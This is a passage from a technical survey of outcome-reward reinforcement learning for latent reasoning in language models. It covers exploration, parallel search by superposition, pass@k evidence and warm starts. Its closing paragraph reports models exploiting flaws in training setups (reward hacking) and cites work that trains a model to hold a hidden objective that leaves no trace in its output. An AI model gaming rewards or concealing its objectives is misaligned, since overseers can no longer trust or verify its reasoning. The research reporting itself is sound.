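Comparing the weightings gives indirect evidence that early readability does little harm on these benchmarks. If it did much harm, equal weights should do worse than rising ones. The 2.6B model scores 85.0% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024 with equal weights, and 86.8% and 30.0% with rising weights, so neither is consistently better. But Ouro's pretraining had already pushed every pass towards a readable prediction, so computations that stay unreadable until the end may have been rare before RLTT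 began.

No published experiment on RLTT or LoopRPT directly tests whether pressure to answer in early passes harms learning. A suitable test would use a task that needs several dependent intermediate results and a looped model pretrained with a loss on only the last pass. If the model learned the task in four passes with GRPO but not with RLTT, the pressure to answer early would be the likely cause.

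## Which latent strategies outcome reward can find

Reward can't strengthen a strategy that training never reaches. A single update with score-function credit can strengthen only what the model already samples. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, a problem with no correct rollout provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. Many researchers hold that this limit applies to all reinforcement learning, but each update changes what the model samples next, and backpropagated credit doesn't require the thoughts to vary.

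### How far noise reaches in one step

Suppose a thought is a single number $z$, the model currently places it at 0, and the answer is right only if $z$ lies between 2.5 and 3.5. The table compares four ways of producing the thought. In the last row, the model samples a word instead, and the word whose embedding is 3 has probability 0.05.

| Randomness in the thought | Chance of success per rollout | Chance that a group of 32 contains a success |
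|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.33$ | about 2 in $10^{14}$ | about 6 in $10^{13}$ |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.6% | 17% |
| Sampled word | 5% | 81% |

With noise of 1, about one rollout in 167 succeeds, and each success pulls the mean strongly towards the target. With noise of 0.33, only about one rollout in 56 trillion succeeds, so in practice the model never receives a reward. The sampled word has an advantage because it jumps straight to 3, however far away that is.

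Real embeddings are much further apart. A different word lies about 240 standard deviations away by the earlier estimate for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 7.6 for the near edge of the target here. Noise can still redirect a chain when the model barely favors one word over another, because a tiny displacement may reverse that preference and make the later thoughts diverge. Noise mostly reaches strategies the model was already close to choosing.

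Unlimited attempts don't give a useful boundary either. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once under unlimited resampling. A Gaussian gives every interval nonzero probability, so even the target that takes 56 trillion rollouts falls inside the boundary, as does any finite chain of words sampled from the full vocabulary. Training depends on whether a success turns up within a feasible number of rollouts.

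### Small steps up a slope

Now let the chance of a correct answer rise steadily, from 0.2 at $z = 0$ to 0.8 at $z = 3$. The reward is still 1 or 0, but thoughts slightly above the mean now succeed slightly more often than thoughts below it. If $\mu$ is the mean and $p(z)$ the chance of success, the average score-function credit is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] \approx 0.2.$$

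With a step size of 0.5, the mean rises by 0.1 per update on average, so it gets from 0 to 3 in about 30 updates. The noise can stay at 0.33 throughout. A group of 32 rollouts gives an update in the right direction only about four times in five, so the mean sometimes moves the wrong way. Even so, training reaches a thought that the original model had almost no chance of sampling.

Training on problems the model sometimes solves can also help with harder ones, because it changes weights the model uses for both. The model may then start to produce correct rollouts on some of the harder problems. So it is misleading to say that, over training as a whole, reward only strengthens what the model samples, even though this is true of each update.

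Small steps fail to reach a better strategy when the thoughts in between succeed less often than the current one. Suppose a thought within 0.5 of 0 succeeds 20% of the time, one between 2.5 and 3.5 succeeds 90% of the time, and every other thought fails. With noise of 0.33, the update pushes any small drift back towards 0. With noise of 1, enough rollouts land between 2.5 and 3.5 that the average update points towards 3 all the way from 0.

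However, the wider noise lowers the initial success rate from 17% to 8%. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises theoretical work on a similar tradeoff, in which high certainty allows precise execution but inhibits exploration.

### Directions that no rollout has tried

Backpropagated credit can follow the slope without any noise in the thoughts. If every rollout has the same thought $z$ and only the answer $y$ varies, the average credit to the thought is

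$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R(y)\,\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid z)}{\partial z}\right] = \frac{dp}{dz}.$$

In the sloping example this is 0.2, the same as with noise, and the thought again needs about 30 updates to reach 3. A real thought has thousands of coordinates, and backpropagation calculates a separate derivative for each from a single rollout. It can therefore move the thought in a direction in which the rollouts have never varied.

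But a derivative only describes the area right around the current thought. Near $z = 0$, the chance of success is zero in the first example and a constant 20% in the example with the gap. The derivative is therefore zero in both, and the thought doesn't move. Sampling with noise of 1 would eventually reach the better region in both cases.

The two routes therefore fail on different problems. Score-function credit needs a rollout that happens to do better, while backpropagated credit needs reward to improve continuously on the way to the better strategy. Backpropagation is unlikely to move a model from one strategy to another if the vectors between them produce neither, as in the averaging problem that *Latent-GRPO* describes. Dropout-GRPO combines random variation with gradients through the thoughts, which could help with such gaps, although a dropout rate of 10% is probably enough to cross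 only narrow ones.

### The case for parallel search

The strategy researchers most often hope to find is parallel search, in which one thought carries several lines of reasoning at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Ouro's) proves that a two-layer network can do this on a graph problem. The prompt lists a graph's directed edges, a root node and two candidate destinations, and the model must decide which candidate the root can reach.

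Write $\mathcal V_c$ for the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the root and $u_v$ for the embedding of node $v$. Zhu and colleagues construct weights for which the thought at step $c$ is

$$z_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal V_c|}}\sum_{v \in \mathcal V_c} u_v.$$

If the edges run from r to a and b, from a to c, and from b to d, the first thought is $(u_r + u_a + u_b)/\sqrt 3$. The second contains all five nodes with equal weight. A chain of words would have to choose between a and b and might need to go back and try the other.

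In the construction, the first layer copies the two ends of every edge onto the token that marks that edge. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges that start at a node it already contains, and adds the nodes where those edges end. The network then removes weak stray components and evens out the weights. After the last thought, it compares the two candidates and answers with the one more strongly present.

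The construction needs only as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest number of steps separating a node from another it can reach. For a chain of thought written in words, the best known result for a network of fixed depth uses on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. No one has proved that words need more steps than continuous thoughts, and Zhu and colleagues leave that lower bound to future work. The construction also makes every token's direction perpendicular to all the others, which an ordinary language model can't do because it has far more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its embeddings.

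Training can produce something close to this construction. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts solved nearly all the test problems, while models that reasoned in words solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. At the first step, the continuous-thought model's attention to edges it could follow averaged 2.12, against 0.04 for edges it couldn't. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while the edge on the correct path scored 2.23. The search evidently starts broad and narrows towards the answer.

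This training used supervision instead of reward. At stage $i$, the model learned to predict the $i$th node of a correct path after $i$ thoughts. Early on, it can't tell which branch leads to the destination, so spreading probability over the branches is a good way to reduce the loss. Zhu and colleagues also tried using a random node from the edge of the search as the target, and accuracy stayed near perfect. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how the parallel search develops during training on the same kind of graph problem.

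Outcome reward has no loss on intermediate nodes, so it could reinforce parallel search only through the final answer. This is possible in principle, since a thought that keeps both branches lets the model answer correctly whichever branch matters. But in the closest experiment, Gozeten and colleagues first used supervision to teach the model to search, and GRPO then added less than a point on ProsQA, a graph-reasoning benchmark of the same type.

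### What pretrained models do with a mixture

When a soft token mixes several candidate words, pretrained models mostly discard all but the top one. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* tests this with QwQ-32B on nearly a million reasoning steps from competition problems. At steps with a soft token, the model made predictions from the whole mixture, from its top word alone, and from its second word alone. The first two predictions were nearly identical, but the prediction from the second word was often almost as different from the mixture's as two distributions can be.

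Many of these mixtures gave nearly all their weight to one word. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats for the same model's soft tokens, equivalent to a split of about 96% and 4% between two words. A model that ignores a word with 4% of the weight might still use one with a larger share.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* also tested balanced mixtures, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two words that lead to different continuations. It applied the model's output matrix to the intermediate layers to see which words each layer would predict. Both continuations scored higher over the first two or three layers, but then the continuation of the more heavily weighted word dominated and the other faded. This is better evidence that the network itself prunes the alternatives.

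It also explains why soft thinking without noise behaves much like greedy decoding. Across eight benchmarks, three 32-billion-parameter models averaged 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with noise-free soft tokens, compared with 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with sampled words. Zhang and colleagues had reported that soft thinking improved QwQ-32B's results, but here it lowered them. Adding Gumbel noise improved the soft-token results.

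Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the pruning to pretraining. They fed equal mixtures of random words to Pythia-1B, a small open model, and tracked the entropy of its predictions across its layers. Entropy stayed high throughout a randomly initialised network but fell sharply in the last layers of the pretrained one, and this drop grew gradually during pretraining. But a confident prediction doesn't prove that the model discarded any of the words, since it could be a reasonable inference from all of them.

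They then tested whether training on continuous thoughts restores parallel search. They used Coconut's supervised method to train four pretrained models, with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA, and trained other models from scratch on a simplified version. The table shows accuracy with the latent thoughts in place and with them removed.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
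|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2 135M, pretrained | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M, pretrained | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, pretrained | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| Eight layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| Twelve layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The pretrained models don't need their latent thoughts. On a task that Hao and colleagues designed to require a search over several paths, the final destination dominated GPT-2's latent steps from the beginning, whereas a model that reasoned in words favoured the next node first and the destination only at the end. The latent model seems to have found the answer in a single pass and then kept it through the remaining steps.

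The models trained from scratch rely on their thoughts, which gave weight to both the correct next node and its neighbours. But the drop in accuracy when the thoughts are removed exaggerates how much information they carry. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so a score of 13.8% without the thoughts means that removing them also disrupted how the model answers.

Width mattered more than depth. Models with 64 or fewer coordinates never exceeded 68.3%, even with twelve layers. This fits the theory, because the construction uses three separate copies of the token space, which takes at least 120 coordinates for the 40 tokens in this task.

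The pruning makes parallel search hard for outcome reward to find. As long as the later layers treat a mixture as its top word, keeping a second line of reasoning in the thought doesn't help the answer, so training gets little gradient toward keeping one. Reward would first have to change how the network processes mixtures. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test models trained with reward, but suggest testing Butt and colleagues' models next. Those models reasoned best in ordinary words after training, so their gains are unlikely to have come from parallel search.

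Even a model that kept both words might not be searching usefully. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that many soft tokens mix symbols such as "(" and "{", which reflects uncertainty about punctuation rather than method. They suggest that the main advantage of continuous thoughts may instead be that they can represent intermediate results that have no equivalent in words. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that soft tokens are less expressive when the model's response to a mixture is far from the average of its responses to the separate words.

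### New ability or preserved variety

Researchers often use pass@k as evidence of new strategies because they can't observe the strategies directly. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute about how to interpret this measure for reasoning in words. It compared trained models with their starting points over many attempts and found that reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 without raising pass@k at large $k$, and sometimes lowers the latter.

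Training can easily raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@32. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5%. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0, average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 50%, while average pass@32 falls from 90% to 50%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues the pessimistic view that, without outside exploration, reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model's distribution already contains. Distillation from another model or an explicit search could add something new. However, what the distribution "already contains" can include extremely unlikely strategies. In the sloping example, training can raise a probability of 2 in $10^{14}$ to a useful level if better thoughts lie along the way.

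*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies that a lower pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the starting model hadn't solved in 256 attempts, and stopped solving others that the starting model had solved. The number of newly solved problems is weak evidence by itself. Even without training, a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256.

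A second experiment, which avoids this issue, restricted updates to problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. The success counts presumably came from earlier attempts, since GRPO would learn nothing from a problem if all eight rollouts in the current batch failed. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row 66% of the time, so these problems were hard but not necessarily out of reach. The result supports the idea that reward can extend what a model solves in practice if training concentrates on problems at the edge of its ability.

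Much of the published advantage of continuous thoughts is over models trained on words, which may have lost variety. Preserving variety doesn't fully explain the gains over untrained models that Butt and colleagues found on OlympiadBench, or the smaller average gains of SofT-GRPO and LEPO. But these gains could still come from making rare successes more common. If a problem's success rate rises from 0.1% to 2%, pass@1 rises by less than two points, but pass@32 rises from 3% to 48%.

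Tang and colleagues make a stronger claim for Multiplex Thinking, suggesting that its lead over word training at 1,024 attempts on AIME 2025 comes from correct reasoning paths that word reasoning has a negligible probability of producing. But every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, more than either model did. The models don't guess uniformly, but with so many attempts some correct answers must come from faulty reasoning, and more varied sampling produces more of them. This affects the leads at 32 or 64 attempts less, since uniform guessing would solve only 3% to 6% of the problems.

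When a model reasons in words, a reader can check whether a correct answer followed from correct steps. A reader can't directly check continuous thoughts this way, so a high pass@k is weaker evidence that a latent model has found a new strategy. Convincing evidence would require testing the model on problems that the starting model fails over many attempts, both in words and in latent mode, with a fresh set of attempts after training to rule out luck. Changing the continuous thoughts should also make the answers wrong. No published latent method has passed all of these tests.

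### What the warm start supplies

Methods differ in how much of the latent strategy exists before reward begins.

| What comes before the reward | Methods | Form of the thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| No latent examples | Gaussian soft tokens, SofT-GRPO, LEPO, Multiplex Thinking, HRPO | Word embeddings, or mixtures close to them |
| Written solutions converted into latent steps | GRPO on Coconut, Dropout-GRPO, SLPO on hidden states, CoLaR, NF-CoT, Latent-GRPO, Switch, HyRea, HybridAgent | Hidden states, compressed vectors or dense mixtures |
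| Pretraining with loops | GRPO and RLTT on Ouro | Repeated passes before each word |

*Latent-GRPO* argues that latent reinforcement learning alone can't reliably induce latent reasoning in a model that reasons in words. Butt and colleagues needed no latent examples, but they trained models for a different kind of latent reasoning, which uses noisy inputs that stay near familiar embeddings. *Latent-GRPO* aims for chains a fraction of the usual length, in which each thought has to replace several words. The table suggests that reward alone can teach a model to reason with noisy inputs, while every method that produces the shorter chains relies on examples.

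Skipping the warm start therefore limits which strategies reward can find. The network can already use thoughts made from word embeddings, so some early rollouts succeed and reward can reinforce them. But because these thoughts are built from word embeddings, the strategies found this way are close to ones that words could express. Hidden states have fewer such limits, but a network can't use them without training.

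The distilled Qwen models used in SofT-GRPO and Multiplex Thinking could reason at length before this training, and Butt and colleagues suspect that Llama 8B had seen GSM8K before. Reward may have taught these models to use a new kind of input, but they largely knew how to solve the problems already.

A warm start can also be hard to build. *Latent-GRPO* starts from general instruction-tuned and mathematics models because the training data of existing reasoning models isn't public, and without it no equally good latent version of those models can be prepared. Training can still be fragile after a warm start. Ordinary GRPO collapsed every time on the warm-started models, so the paper omits those results from its main tables.

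Reward can greatly improve a model after a successful warm start, as it did for the Qwen model in *Latent-GRPO*. But the latent format and the compressed steps came from the warm-start examples, and no one has shown that the gain involved a new kind of latent computation. Supervision can also teach a model to bypass its latent thoughts, as the ProsQA results show, and a reward based only on the answer does not discourage this.

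### Models and tasks tested so far

Most models in these reward experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest, HybridAgent, has 14 billion. The looped models have 1.4 or 2.6 billion. Tests of what happens inside the thoughts used different models, including a 32-billion-parameter model without latent training, fine-tuned models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and small networks trained from scratch on graph puzzles. No study has yet looked for parallel search in a large model trained with outcome reward.

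Most of the training problems are mathematical, with short answers that a program can check. The rest involve Python programming, question answering with retrieved documents, logic and other generated puzzles, spatial questions about images, and tasks that require tools. Mathematics suits outcome reward because even a weak model sometimes gets the right answer, but many of the problems have standard written methods, so a model has little need for a strategy that words can't express. Graph search is a better test of parallel reasoning, but the models that learned to search graphs were trained with supervision.

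In the reported cases of reward hacking in latent training, models exploited flaws in the setup, such as the stopping rule in Tang and colleagues' work. Separately, *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) uses synthetic rules to show that a model can be deliberately trained to have a hidden objective that determines its output without leaving a trace in that output.
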